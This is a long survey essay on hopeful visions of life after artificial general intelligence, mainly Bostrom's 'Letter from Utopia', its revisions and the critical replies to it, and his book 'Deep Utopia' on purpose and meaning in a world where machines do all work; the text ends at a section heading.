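# Positive visions of life after AGI in existential-risk fiction, essays and contests

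## What positive post-AGI visions are and where they came from

Positive post-AGI visions describe life going well after people build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. The best-known examples come from people who work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the future's potential value. Over about twenty years, they have written these visions as letters, philosophy, short stories, contest entries and year-by-year scenarios.

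These writers are known for describing catastrophe, but many of them say they also need a picture of success and still don't have one. In January 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, opened a contest for hopeful futures. Its announcement, *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, complained that "not nearly enough effort" went into imagining them. The computer scientist David Duvenaud convened a workshop on civilisation after AGI in July 2025. He hoped more people would notice there was "basically no plan or positive vision out there", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. Six months later, *Viatopia* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, said that "almost no one has articulated a positive vision"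 of what comes after that transition. In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that people "can't even visualize what AI going well could look like".

Many descriptions of good futures exist, so the complaint is wrong if taken literally. One critic commented under the contest announcement that lots of effort goes into imagining good futures, and that the institute simply disliked the results. The people making the complaint want something narrower. Duvenaud, in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, asks for a plausible trajectory in which human interests still count after AGI, and describes the best existing plan as "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". Forethought wants a "north star" for choosing between policies. The heads of the AI companies have published hopeful futures full of cured diseases and shared prosperity, yet the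 organisers of the Foresight Institute's 2026 workshop, *After AGI*, still asked participants what a great future would be beyond "today but richer and healthier".

Even sympathetic readers can struggle to like the existing works. Wehner (2025), in *Envision paradise in the face of catastrophe*, describes reading visions of better futures for a course on AGI strategy and "bouncing off of them" because averting disaster seemed more urgent. Wehner later concluded that the end goal matters for steering. Others have blamed the writing itself, or argued that a truly good future would frighten anyone alive today.

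Three more terms recur in this literature. Superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or humanity intend, and nearly every good future assumes that somebody managed it. Takeoff is the passage from AGI to far stronger AI. People call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes, and the speed a writer expects affects how familiar their imagined future can look. Someone who expects superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI won't believe in a world that has had AGI for five years and still has the same great powers in rough balance. Several readers raised this objection to the contest's ground rules.

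Utopia here means a future that is possible and much better than the present. Forethought uses "utopianism" more narrowly, to mean the project of working out an ideal end state and aiming at it. It rejects that project because one generation's perfect society has so often looked dystopian to the next. Worldbuilding is the construction of a detailed, consistent fictional world. People in this field use it to explore where the real world might go, rather than to serve a plot as novelists and screenwriters do.

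### The people and the works

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher, directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2005 until it closed in April 2024, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. Much of the early academic work on existential risk came from the institute. Two websites brought the discussion to a wider public. LessWrong is a forum on reasoning and AI that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays, and the Effective Altruism Forum serves a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The Future of Life Institute provided funding and ran contests. The Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit founded in 1986, runs a programme called Existential Hope, named after the chance of an event that greatly and lastingly raises the expected value of the future. According to the institute's *Existential Hope* page, the programme aims to "empower coordination towards flourishing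 futures".

The people and groups calling for positive visions form a small circle. Speakers at the Foresight Institute's *2023 Existential Hope Day* (2023) included the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, Anna Yelizarova of the Future of Life Institute, two of Foresight's leaders and a researcher from the Future of Humanity Institute. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a recommended grant of $485,000 to expand Existential Hope, with the stated objective of "compelling, actionable visions" (*Foresight Institute*, 2026). So when several of these groups agree that the world lacks positive visions, that is closer to one opinion than to several independent ones.

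The AI safety movement began with hopeful visions, according to Rudolf Laine and Florence Hinder in *Positive visions for AI* (2024). They trace it to a mailing list called SL4, where Yudkowsky and others discussed, and aimed for, an intelligence explosion and the colonisation of the universe. Laine and Hinder say the visions shrank as the technology drew nearer. People who thought extinction was likely and close focused entirely on preventing it, people in policy dropped the science fiction to look less weird, and progress in machine learning pulled researchers towards concrete technical problems. This is two insiders' impression, not measured data, but Bostrom's case fits it. After the book *Superintelligence*, many people saw Bostrom as a prophet of doom. Chace (2016), in *Letter from Utopia*, answered them by linking to a piece of "extraordinarily uplifting" optimism that Bostrom had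 posted ten years before.

The main works are listed below, with dates mostly from *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, and from the forum's *Flourishing futures* topic log.

- About 2006: Bostrom posts the first version of "Letter from Utopia", in which a possible future self writes to a living human.
- 2009: Yudkowsky's Fun Theory essays ask what a utopia would need to contain to be worth wanting.
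- 2022: the Future of Life Institute runs its worldbuilding contest, set in 2045.
- 2023: the same institute follows with a podcast series on hopeful futures, *Imagine A World*.
- March 2024: Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* takes up what people would do once nothing needs their effort.
- October 2024: Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, sets out the benefits of powerful AI in "Machines of Loving Grace".
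- 2025: Richard Ngo's short story "The Gentle Romance" follows one person from using an AI assistant to a wholly virtual life.
- January 2026: *Viatopia* proposes aiming for a good waystation instead of a final destination.
- July 2026: the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, releases *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reports as a call to delay superintelligence until 2040.
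- September 2026: the Cambridge academic Stephen Cave argues for a humbler utopianism on the website of Google DeepMind's new institute.

The first date is approximate. Bostrom dates *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom (2008), to "circa 2006" in his own note, and the text kept changing. Miah (2007), *Letter to Utopia*, replied to version 1.4 in November 2007, a journal printed Bostrom's letter in 2008, and the current version, 3.3, dates from 2020.

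### Why write a good future at all

One reason to write positive visions is to know what is at stake. The definition of existential risk already depends on some idea of a good future, since nobody can say how bad a catastrophe would be without some idea of what it would prevent. Positive visions also discourage people from settling for survival. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* says that humanity could avoid every obvious catastrophe and "still end up far short of what's possible". Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, likewise holds that averting apocalypse is not enough. This argument only requires readers to accept that life could be very much better than it is, and a vague vision can convince them of that about as well as a precise one.

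The Future of Life Institute reasoned that to push technology in a good direction "we need to know what we're aiming for", and that people must first imagine the futures they could plausibly have. The Forum survey adds that "not catastrophe" covers too many possible futures to serve as a guide. Once people have a desirable outcome in mind, they can reason backwards to the decisions and institutions that might lead to it.

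Forethought's example of where this would matter is the choice between accelerating AI, to cure disease and reach abundance as soon as possible, and slowing down to invest in wisdom, security and the ability to coordinate. Fixing the most urgent problem first, and then the next, doesn't settle this choice when many huge problems arrive together. Alexander reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has a more modest use in mind for Plan A, as a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes to ban data centres or promises a job retraining programme, a voter can ask where the proposal would lead and whether that is as good as Plan A.

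Positive visions can also steer people wrongly. One commenter on the contest worried that writers would get their happy endings by making favourable assumptions about facts nobody controls, such as the speed of takeoff or the difficulty of alignment. The commenter compared this to writing optimistic stories about COVID in January 2020 in which the virus turns out not to be very infectious. Lockdowns designed around those stories might have been harsh enough to do damage but too weak to stop the virus. The worry seems right, and it means the steering argument supports only visions whose writers are honest about their assumptions.

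Another argument for positive visions is that they can motivate people. The Forum survey says that thinking too much about catastrophe can paralyse some people. In the notes to *Existential Hope Worldbuilding 1st place Cities of Orare*, the Foresight Institute's podcast hosts say they collect hopeful scenarios so that more people will commit to creating a brighter future. Alexander writes that he was "kind of" in despair for a year or two, caught between an uncontrolled race to superintelligence and the long record of harm from blocking technology, until Plan A offered a way to do something good. These sources report how people feel, but don't measure whether hopeful texts change what readers do.

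These organisations also care about the public's mood. When the Foresight Institute offered $10,000 for the best hopeful meme, it pointed out in *Launching the $10,000 Existential Hope Meme Prize* that the common reference points for the future are things like *Black Mirror* and *1984*. The Future of Life Institute was more concerned with tactics, because vivid warnings can make people react to the mere possibility of disaster, whatever its probability. The standard remedy is to pair a warning with a positive message, but the institute found that it had little content for such a message.

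Laine and Hinder go further and suggest, more speculatively, that pessimism may be self-fulfilling, because AI systems learn how AIs behave partly from what people write about them. The contest's harshest critic attacked the whole line of thought, arguing that making people feel better about the future does harm if the vision is misleading. A false vision can motivate people as well as a true one can, so a vision's power to motivate is not evidence that it is good.

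### Predictions, plans, visions and stories

People tend to call all of these works visions, and then judge them by tests that fit only some of them.

A prediction states what its author thinks will probably happen, and events can prove it wrong. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, was a prediction. In Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*, Kokotajlo describes it as a year-by-year best guess. It ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, according to the introduction to a later interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

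A plan sets out what somebody should do. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement describes Plan A as "a recommendation, not a prediction", though one its writers think "plausible enough to aim for". The plan fails if governments could not carry out the steps, or if the steps would not lead where the writers say. Unlike a forecast, it does not fail just because the US government ignores it. It still contains predictions. Alexander explains that the writers have the United States make only good choices, while every other country acts as it naturally would, which includes trying to thwart America.

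A vision describes a world worth reaching, and its author need not think that world likely or know how to get there. Bostrom's letter is purely a vision. Its narrator says, "I can pass you no blueprint for Utopia, no timetable or roadmap", and offers only an assurance that a much better life is possible. The Future of Life Institute asked its contestants for something between a vision and a plan. It told them that worldbuilding was "not prediction", so their worlds did not have to be the most probable ones, but they had to be plausible and include a timeline. One defender of the contest argued that an improbable but specific story can be a good way to state a goal, and compared it to the early business plan of a rocket company that intends to fund its way to Mars.

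A story is a form that any of the other three can take. According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, fiction makes a future concrete and helps readers grasp it emotionally, while analysis only specifies it. The survey's main example is Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which come from outside the community and depict a society that superintelligent machines look after. Heads of AI companies often cite the novels as a model, and the novels may have shaped ideas of a good future as much as any essay. But a story need not commit its author to anything. The survey values "The Gentle Romance" partly because it leaves readers unsure whether the ending is utopian at all.

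All of these works can be judged by whether they gave anyone a target or only a mood. A target is a vision specific enough to guide choices now and for people to tell whether those choices are bringing it closer. A mood is the hope or motivation that stays with a reader, whatever the work says about what to do.

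## Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" and lives better than any we know

Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" begins "Dear Human" and is signed "Your Possible Future Self". The narrator, a being of vast intellect and happiness who does not exist yet, asks for the reader's help in coming to exist. Bostrom published the seven-page letter in April 2008 in an academic journal, *Studies in Ethics, Law, and Technology*.

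The narrator is the reader's future self, so what would otherwise be a plea on behalf of strangers appeals partly to self-interest. But the narrator also speaks for unborn children and for artificial persons nobody has built, and self-interest gives the reader no reason to help them. The case for creating them depends on the idea that it is good to bring happy people into existence, which Bostrom takes for granted here.

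### How the argument runs

The narrator begins by asking whether the reader has ever had a moment of bliss, in creative work, in love, or talking with friends on a terrace at night. In the best of these moments, people feel that they had been asleep until then and wonder why life can't always be like this. An hour later, ordinary life has settled over everything like soot, and soon they hardly believe the feeling was possible. The narrator grants that the return to normal comes as a relief, because humans "are not built for lasting bliss", but urges the reader to hold on to the memory as evidence that life can be better.

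The narrator says that the memory of the reader's best moment only hints at how much better life in Utopia is. In the current version, the narrator says that this moment is no closer to life in Utopia than the word "sun" in yellow ink is to the sun. The narrator has read every library and experienced human life in slums, palaces and factories, and believes that some ideas can form only in a mind with that much experience. So Utopia offers more than a greater amount of the pleasures we have now. It is enough for the reader to know human life at its best and improve on it step by step, as gradually as a baby grows into an adult, without understanding what else Utopia offers.

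Wishing, meditation and acts of parliament won't get anyone there. The narrator calls for technology, and for three transformations:

- **Secure life.** People should attack the causes of early death, and ageing above all, then find ways to move their minds into something more durable than a brain. Liquid nitrogen can serve "as a backup", a reference to freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. Any death before the end of the universe comes too soon if the life is good.
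- **Expand cognition.** This covers general intelligence and also special faculties such as music, humour, nurturing and gossip. A world without music would be a poor one, yet a creature without ears would never know what it was missing. Humans may lack other senses of the same kind.
- **Elevate well-being.** Relieving misery is urgent, but the narrator adds a separate "upside imperative" to open up enjoyments that nobody has yet felt.

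Most of the warnings concern well-being. The narrator says that all emotions have a function, so removing suffering carelessly may damage people's capacity for well-being. "Fools will build fools' paradises", the narrator says, and advises going slowly until people have the wisdom to do it right. The narrator also fears that the pursuit of Utopia will bring out the worst in people, and tells them to change course if they notice signs of danger. The text is cautious for one so rapturous, but the narrator never explains how people would know they had enough wisdom, or what the signs of danger would be.

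### What the rewriting changed

The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Bostrom co-founded, hosts Bostrom's early web text under the date 31 December 2005. A fuller and more polished text is Bostrom (2010), in *"Letter from Utopia" and Other Triple-S Transhumanist Media*, a blog post that reprints the whole Letter. It is close to the journal version: a passage that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes from the 2008 printing differs from it by only a few words. (Transhumanism is the movement for using technology to take human capacities beyond their present limits.)

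| | Early web text | 2010 text, close to the 2008 printing | Version 3.3 (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the best human moment | A million light years, against a human peak of eight kilometres | The same | The word "sun" against the sun |
| How minds outlast bodies | Extra hardware, then a move into computers | A move to "more durable media" | The same |
| Religion | "This is not a religious vision" | Worship can be a moment of bliss | So can a prayer that felt heard |
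| Life in Utopia | Almost nothing | Seven one-line answers, on suffering, society, death and so on | The same seven, reworded |
| The reader's power | Success "depends on your actions" | The same | Success "is something you can influence" |

The first version already had all the main steps of the argument and the narrator's admission of having no blueprint. The voice changed most. The early text reads like an explanatory pamphlet, sets as the goal "asymptotically zero involuntary mortality over cosmological timescales", and ends with a call for humanity to break out of its cage. Later versions cut the jargon and the call, and with them the word "involuntary", which had made clear that people in Utopia could still choose to die.

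Bostrom also became more polite to humans. The early text includes the line "You need to grow up", which was still in a draft that a medievalists' blog quoted in May 2007. By 2010, the narrator instead challenges people to become fully what they already are "in hope and potential". The 2020 narrator only believes that human ingenuity will find a way, while earlier narrators were sure of it. Carlsmith recommends the 2008 version because the 2020 revision removed or edited some favourite passages. The removed passages include the one Carlsmith quotes, in which the narrator urges readers to search their yellowing photographs for proof of a higher life.

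### The philosophical claim underneath

The Letter assumes that some ways of living are extremely valuable and that present-day humans cannot live them. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) defends that assumption in academic prose. Bostrom first circulated the paper in 2006, around the time of the first Letter, and its three parts match the Letter's three transformations.

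Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one "posthuman capacity", meaning a general capacity far beyond what any current human could reach without new technology. The general capacities are healthspan (the ability to stay healthy and active), cognition and emotion. Someone with an ordinary mind who stayed vigorous for five hundred years would count. Bostrom argues that some possible posthuman lives would be very good, and that for most people now alive it could be good to become posthuman in some way. He grants that other posthuman lives would be wretched, and sets aside whether becoming posthuman is feasible, what it would cost and how it would affect society.

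The case for healthspan rests mostly on how people behave when the choice is real. In one survey, only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. Yet 64% of them said reaching 100 would be worth a lifetime of careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking, even though those conditions should make the offer less attractive. Bostrom suspects that people answered the first question in a way that made them sound at peace with death. Among 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not give up any remaining time in exchange for excellent health.

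On cognition, Bostrom argues that talented people seem at least as keen to improve as everyone else. A gifted musician practises more than someone with no ear for music, and would probably keep practising in solitary confinement, with nobody to impress. If each gain in ability is worth having up to the top of the human range, it would be odd for the value to stop exactly there. Bostrom bases this on anecdote and personal observation, and acknowledges that the best musicians may be the people who most wanted musical ability to begin with.

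Bostrom says emotion is the hardest case, since it is unclear what a posthuman level of emotion would be. He doubts that the best human characters are already close to the maximum, though they might be. There may be feelings that human brains cannot produce, just as young children cannot grasp why adults make such a fuss about romantic love.

The second thesis raises a problem about identity. It may be better to be Joseph Haydn than an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, but Bloggs gains nothing if he has to vanish so that a Haydn can take his place. Bostrom replies that a person could become posthuman and keep their memories, projects and friends, especially if the change were gradual and they freely chose each step. Growing up changes a child at least as much, and we don't usually think of that as a misfortune. The Letter makes the same comparison with its baby. The comparison is more convincing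 for someone who gains a long healthy life than for the Letter's narrator, whose thoughts are supposedly as far from human thoughts as the sun is from a word.

### Do remembered peaks show that higher ones exist?

The memory of bliss proves that life can be as good as the best anyone has felt, at least for a few minutes. Carlsmith accepts this as close to proof, but he also says that people "basically know" the peaks could be far higher, which takes more argument.

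Whether bliss could last is uncertain. Some peak experiences may be wonderful partly because they are rare. In the posthuman paper, Bostrom allows that humans as they are now may be unable to stay much happier without mania or some similar imbalance. A different sort of mind, which nobody has yet built, might manage it if greater and lesser degrees of pleasure could guide its behaviour as pleasure and pain guide ours.

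Carlsmith appeals to physics to argue for how good the best lives could be. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and sends signals at a few hundred metres a second at most, far below what physics permits. Small changes in its chemistry make the difference between misery and joy, and modest changes in design separate a monkey from a person. This is good evidence that very different minds are possible, but weaker evidence that their lives would be worth more. Carlsmith acknowledges this gap, and his best guess is that if the argument fails, it's because human values are small, so that people don't or can't care about anything much deeper than what they have now.

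Bostrom also makes an argument that doesn't rely on memories of bliss. Posthuman capacities would open up a far larger set of possible lives than human capacities do, so there is little reason to suppose that the human set already contains all the best ones. Bostrom compares humanity to a tribe that has never left its narrow valley. When a sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and a sea, the tribe should expect to find something valuable out there. If posthumans could still live in all the ways humans can, the best posthuman life must be at least as good as the best human one. But it might be only slightly better, and the larger set will also contain more terrible lives. The analogy is also imperfect because the tribe knows what it wants from the land, while a posthuman would judge by new tastes.

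Bostrom calls the argument defeasible, meaning that new information could overturn it. It succeeds on those terms, because it would be a strange coincidence if a brain that evolved on the savannah happened to be capable of the best possible life. The argument doesn't establish how much better life could get, and the million light years in the early drafts are a figure of speech.

### Concrete and sublime utopias

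Carlsmith sorts visions of utopia into concrete and sublime. A concrete utopia has details on a human scale, such as common property, new sexual customs, or one of Carlsmith's friends' plan to sit on a giant pile of pizza and play video games all day. Carlsmith worries more that such utopias are too small than that they sound unappealing, which is the usual complaint. To illustrate this, Carlsmith borrows Bostrom's example of great apes who are deciding whether to evolve into humans and list having a lot of bananas as an advantage. Humans can have unlimited bananas, but the apes would have missed nearly everything about human life.

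A sublime utopia avoids that mistake by stressing how far the future lies beyond present understanding, but Carlsmith worries that it may end up with no content. A heaven where families reunite and angels sing hymns means something to people, even those who dislike hymns, but most are unmoved by a heaven of eternal union with God, which no finite mind can comprehend. Holden Karnofsky, another writer in this circle, classes the Letter as an abstract utopia for a similar reason.

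Carlsmith considers the Letter the best sublime utopia because Bostrom ties the incomprehensible part to something readers have felt. They can imagine going much further in the direction of their best moments. Carlsmith expects that people who truly understood such a future would recognise it as a greater form of what they had felt. That is a hope about human values, which the argument from physics can't support. Still, Bostrom's method gives readers a familiar experience to start from, which most descriptions of the ineffable don't.

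### Miah's reply

The same issue of the journal published a reply, *Letter to Utopia, v1.0* (Miah, 2007), by Andy Miah, an academic who writes about science and new media. Writing as "Your Previous Self", Miah is polite but has many questions, including who chose the narrator to speak for everyone. Miah can't speak for all of humanity, and points out that in some countries a dull commuter train, the narrator's symbol of numbing routine, would be something to work towards. Miah is also wary of any being that announces its own superiority, given what people who believed in superior races have done.

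Bostrom has a partial answer to the last point. The posthuman paper separates how well a person's life goes for them from their moral status, and assumes that humans and posthumans have equal status. A posthuman might have a better life than a human, as a healthy person has a better life than a sick one, without having a greater claim to anything. The letter's narrator is less careful, and calls the people who built human culture "homunculi".

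Miah's central objection concerns bliss. The narrator cites the ecstasy of love, which to Miah sounds like young love. Miah's own long relationship grew stronger through hardship, and its happiness is inseparable from the difficult years. Some hardship is worthless, like a lifetime of kidney stones, but raising a child is also hard, and Miah would like to keep that kind of hardship. The objection applies more to the Letter than to the paper. The only suffering left in the Letter is a trace of salt on the cheeks of the old, whereas in the paper Bostrom imagines a 170-year-old who stretches every faculty in new games, works to reduce the suffering of wild animals and helps friends through misfortune.

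Miah also asks how people would know when they had become wise enough to start engineering paradise, given that they have so often moved ahead before the world was ready. Neither the Letter nor its later versions contain an answer. Miah then adds a postscript in which a second letter arrives, apparently from the narrator's successors, saying "It's all gone wrong!" and warning anyone who receives a "Letter from Utopia" to ignore it. The joke has a serious point, since a disastrous future could send an equally glowing letter. The narrator claims to "bear witness", but Bostrom invented the narrator, so this testimony adds no evidence. The argument has to rest on the reader's own memories and on the case for posthuman value.

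### Schuster and Woods on the wish to stop being fragile

Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, who study literature and the environment, offer a more hostile reading in *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory* (2021). They criticize Bostrom's thought as a whole. Existentialist philosophers held that people care about things, and find meaning in them, because their lives are fragile and will end. Schuster and Woods argue that Bostrom wants to "de-existentialize the human", replacing that precarious life with something secure and calculated. They see the project as self-defeating, because it promises a richer human existence while removing what makes existence matter.

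This exaggerates what the Letter describes. People in Utopia still face death, "the darkness that ultimately surrounds all life", and their society is never finished. A person who lives for a thousand years can still lose a friend. Another of the pair's complaints doesn't fit the Letter either. In *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, an episode of the podcast The Good Robot, they object that Bostrom has a thin, rationalistic idea of intelligence that leaves out its emotional, artistic and social forms, but the Letter's second transformation is full of these.

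Their question "Can Utopia be compulsory?" is harder to dismiss. They draw on Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who argued that people owe future generations a habitable world with human beings in it. He thought nobody has a duty to make anyone perfect or to end all suffering, and no generation may make permanent choices of this kind for its successors. Bostrom's paper is compatible with most of that, since it claims only that becoming posthuman could be good for most people, and allows that a man devoted to a wife who hates the idea might do better to stay as he is. The Letter goes much further, with an upside imperative, a claim that pleasure is the birthright of every creature, and a definition of guilt in Utopia as the knowledge that "we could have created Utopia sooner". Readers who accept all that have a duty to hurry, which is hard to reconcile with the advice to go slowly.

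### What the narrator asks for

The narrator ends by asking readers to "help us come into existence". In practice, this means remembering their best moments, supporting research on ageing, the mind and happiness, and taking care. Daniel Speyer has cut Bostrom's text down to a speech for Secular Solstice, a midwinter ceremony with songs and readings.

"Letter from Utopia" has only one line about how people in Utopia live together, which compares society to an unfinished tapestry whose weavers are equal to its threads. The early web text lacks that line. The narrator denies that Utopia is "a form of social organization" and declines to give political advice, while admitting that politics may be decisive. The letter doesn't describe who governs, who owns what or how people settle disputes, and AI appears only as the artificial persons whom humans might one day create. Bostrom left the question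 of what people would do all day to *Deep Utopia*, published sixteen years after the journal version.

Carlsmith thinks it is right to leave out the details, because designing utopia is a job for a wiser and safer species, and people now should protect the possibility of it. But Carlsmith also points out that a real utopia would be a particular physical place, with its own frictions and ways of sharing resources. The Letter gives readers a reason to want such a place to exist and one fairly definite instruction, to fund research on ageing.

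## Deep Utopia and what people would do in a solved world

*Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) spends more than 500 pages on the daily life that the Letter leaves out. Bostrom supposes that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the resulting wealth and near-magical technology. Machines would then do every practical task better than people can, and nobody would need human effort for anything. He calls this condition "post-instrumentality", and a solved world is one whose technology has brought it about. He asks what people would do all day in such a world and what would give their lives meaning.

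Bostrom uses the solved world as a thought experiment and doesn't argue that it is coming. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, quotes his comparison of the exercise to a "philosophical particle accelerator". Just as physicists create extreme conditions to find out what matter consists of, Bostrom removes every practical need to find out what people value for its own sake. In ordinary life, this is hard to separate from what they value because it is useful. Someone who cooks dinner, for example, feeds a family, saves money and has a pleasant hour, and never has to work out which of these mattered.

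### The ladder of utopias

Bostrom distinguishes five kinds of utopia, each more radical than the one before. Smith, in *Nick Bostrom’s Deep Utopia*, a review for The Times of Israel's blogs, gives them in order:

- A governance and culture utopia has better laws and customs, whether on feminist, Marxist or some other lines.
- In a post-scarcity utopia resources are abundant, but people still have to work to put them to use.
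- In a post-work utopia nobody has to hold a job, though people still have chores, and still need to exercise and study.
- A post-instrumental utopia does away with the chores, the exercise and the study as well.
- In a plastic utopia people can also redesign themselves, including their moods, their memories and what they want.

Smith's example is Bill Gates, who doesn't need to work but still has to brush his teeth and go to the gym. In a post-instrumental utopia, his teeth would be cleaned without his noticing, and a pill or a swarm of tiny robots would keep him fit. Most earlier utopian writing describes only the lower levels, where people still have problems but handle them better.

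Even a solved world would not give everyone everything they want. John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago that people would become four to eight times richer and would scarcely need to work. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview, Bostrom estimates that working time has fallen by perhaps 25%, and says that "greed has triumphed over sloth". People spend a lot of the extra money on positional goods, which they value for putting them ahead of others. Two billionaires can't both own the world's longest yacht, for example. So people in a solved world might badly want more than they have, but they wouldn't work for it, because an AI would do the job better and more cheaply. Chace reports two possible exceptions, jobs where customers want a conscious person to serve them and jobs that only someone with moral status can hold, but conscious machines would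 take those too.

The bottom rung would still need politics, because if everybody could live in luxury, the population might grow until nobody could. Land is finite, so Bostrom thinks countries would have to control population together, and might have to agree on this before technology makes agreement impossible. In *Book review* (2024), Bayesian Investor complains that Bostrom raises this problem but leaves readers unable to guess how painful the solution would be. The complaint seems fair, since every higher rung depends on solving the problem.

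### Losing the job and losing the point

Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy". In "deep redundancy", human effort outside work, such as raising a child, also loses its point, because a machine could do the same things at least as well.

Under shallow redundancy, a mother with a young son and an office job would lose the job to an AI. She would also lose the pride of earning a living for her family, but her son would still need someone to feed, teach and comfort him, and she would have all day to do it. To fill the remaining hours, Bostrom proposes what he calls a leisure culture, which would teach people to enjoy hobbies, conversation, nature, sport and the arts. He gives historical cases of people who lived this way. Bayesian Investor also mentions Bostrom's examples of children and pensioners, whom nobody considers failures for not having a job. These examples support Bostrom's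 view that shallow redundancy is a "relatively superficial" problem.

Under deep redundancy, a machine can also raise the boy. In Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Ginevra Davis describes Bostrom's AI nanny, which is endlessly responsive and even "flawed in all the right ways". Every hour of what Bostrom calls "D.I.Y. parenting" would then leave the boy slightly worse off than an hour with the nanny. The mother may still raise him herself, but she would be doing it for her own sake and at his expense. Chace adds that if she lives for many centuries, raising children can't fill enough of that time to give her life its purpose.

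This argument assumes that a child needs a parent only for services that somebody else could provide better. If the boy wants his own mother to sit up with him when he is ill, no nanny can supply that, however good it is. Bostrom later relies on exceptions of this kind.

Many pastimes face the same threat. People would have no reason to exercise for their health if tiny robots could condition their bodies overnight. Studying would be unnecessary if an AI could edit knowledge and skills straight into the brain, a prospect Bostrom examines in a five-page handout. Shopping and gardening would also lose their practical purpose. Much of the appeal of such activities comes from their results, even though people often say they love them for their own sake. Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape. He wonders whether people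 with no rent to pay or teeth to brush would turn into "contented pleasure blobs".

### What Bostrom offers in place of need

In the interview, Bostrom treats purpose as something worthwhile that takes effort over time and draws on a person's different abilities. Little seems to fit that description when there is a machine shortcut to every goal. He responds by adding good things to an empty life one at a time. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, reads these additions as answers to people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating.

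Bostrom first sets aside the benefit of eliminating what is bad, though he thinks that alone might be reason enough to want utopia. He is critical of the present state of nature. In a footnote, he imagines visitors from an advanced civilisation who want to preserve humanity's murderers and death squads as part of Earth's natural splendour, much as people now want to preserve predators.

Bostrom then adds pleasure to the list. He calls it "intellectually uninteresting and trite" but thinks it might matter more than anything else there. He suggests that people who look down on a life of pure pleasure might change their minds if they sampled the pleasure mature technology could provide. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because people who try heroin sometimes change their minds too. A life of pleasure alone would also lack purpose. A machine could add the feeling of profound meaning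 that people report from drugs and mystical visions, but someone who felt it while doing nothing might be mistaken in thinking their life meaningful.

Bostrom next adds what he calls experience texture, which means that the pleasure comes from something worth enjoying, such as beauty, truth or goodness. Some traditional ideas of heaven consist of just this, the contemplation of a perfect God. People with enhanced minds could enjoy art as far beyond Shakespeare as Shakespeare is beyond a tree frog, in Alexander's phrase. Bostrom isn't sure whether somebody who lived for a billion years would run out of art to appreciate. But he points out that some pleasures renew themselves, and that the 162,330th cup of tea, on a 200th birthday, may be as good as one drunk a century earlier. A person with all this is no longer deluded, since the things they love deserve to be loved, but they are still only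 a spectator.

People in a solved world would still have things to do if they did them for their own sake. Someone can enjoy building a sandcastle even if a robot builds a better one. Smith mentions sandcastles, bird-watching and witty banter among Bostrom's suggestions, as well as a friend of Bostrom's who is interested in everything and never seems bored.

For people who want a goal they could fail to reach, Bostrom recommends "artificial purpose". Golfers, for example, try to get a ball into 18 holes using only clubs. They could carry the ball to each hole, but then they wouldn't be playing golf, because the rules are part of the goal. People in utopia could choose not to use their machines, just as climbers choose not to take a helicopter up a mountain. This would restore effort and skill. Whether it would restore purpose depends on whether an arbitrary goal can be worthwhile, and many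 golfers act as if it can.

Some people will want their efforts to make a difference to somebody else. In one of Bostrom's solutions, a person promises to be miserable unless a friend climbs Everest, and has their brain altered if necessary to make the promise binding. This gives the friend a real reason to climb, and the first person has done some good by providing it. Alexander finds this gimmicky. The criticism seems fair, since the misery exists only so that somebody can relieve it. A more natural version is a team that plays for a community that cares about the result.

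Cultural and religious ties are a better source of purpose. A robot can't fast on Yom Kippur on someone's behalf. If a hard-working grandmother hoped that her descendants would remember her, only they can fulfill that hope, and she didn't form it to give them something to do.

In every purpose that survives, the goal specifies who must reach it or by what means. The mother also has such a purpose if her son wants her in particular, since no machine can take her place. People lose the big impersonal purposes, such as curing a disease, because patients don't care who finds the cure. This is a serious loss for some scientists and reformers, but as Alexander says, most people don't live for purposes like that now.

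Meaning is harder to preserve than purpose. Bostrom considers the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life has to be oriented towards the good in a way that actually produces value, which people whose efforts are redundant can't do. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate the good, with better opportunities than anyone has today, and asks why that isn't enough. He also offers his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", under which a life can have meaning without producing anything good. Hammerton considers this theory a reasonable contender but points out that Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals. Anyone who accepts Metz's theory will conclude that life in deep utopia has less meaning, and Bostrom would then have to say that the pleasure and beauty make up for it.

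### The lecture hall, the fox and the space heater

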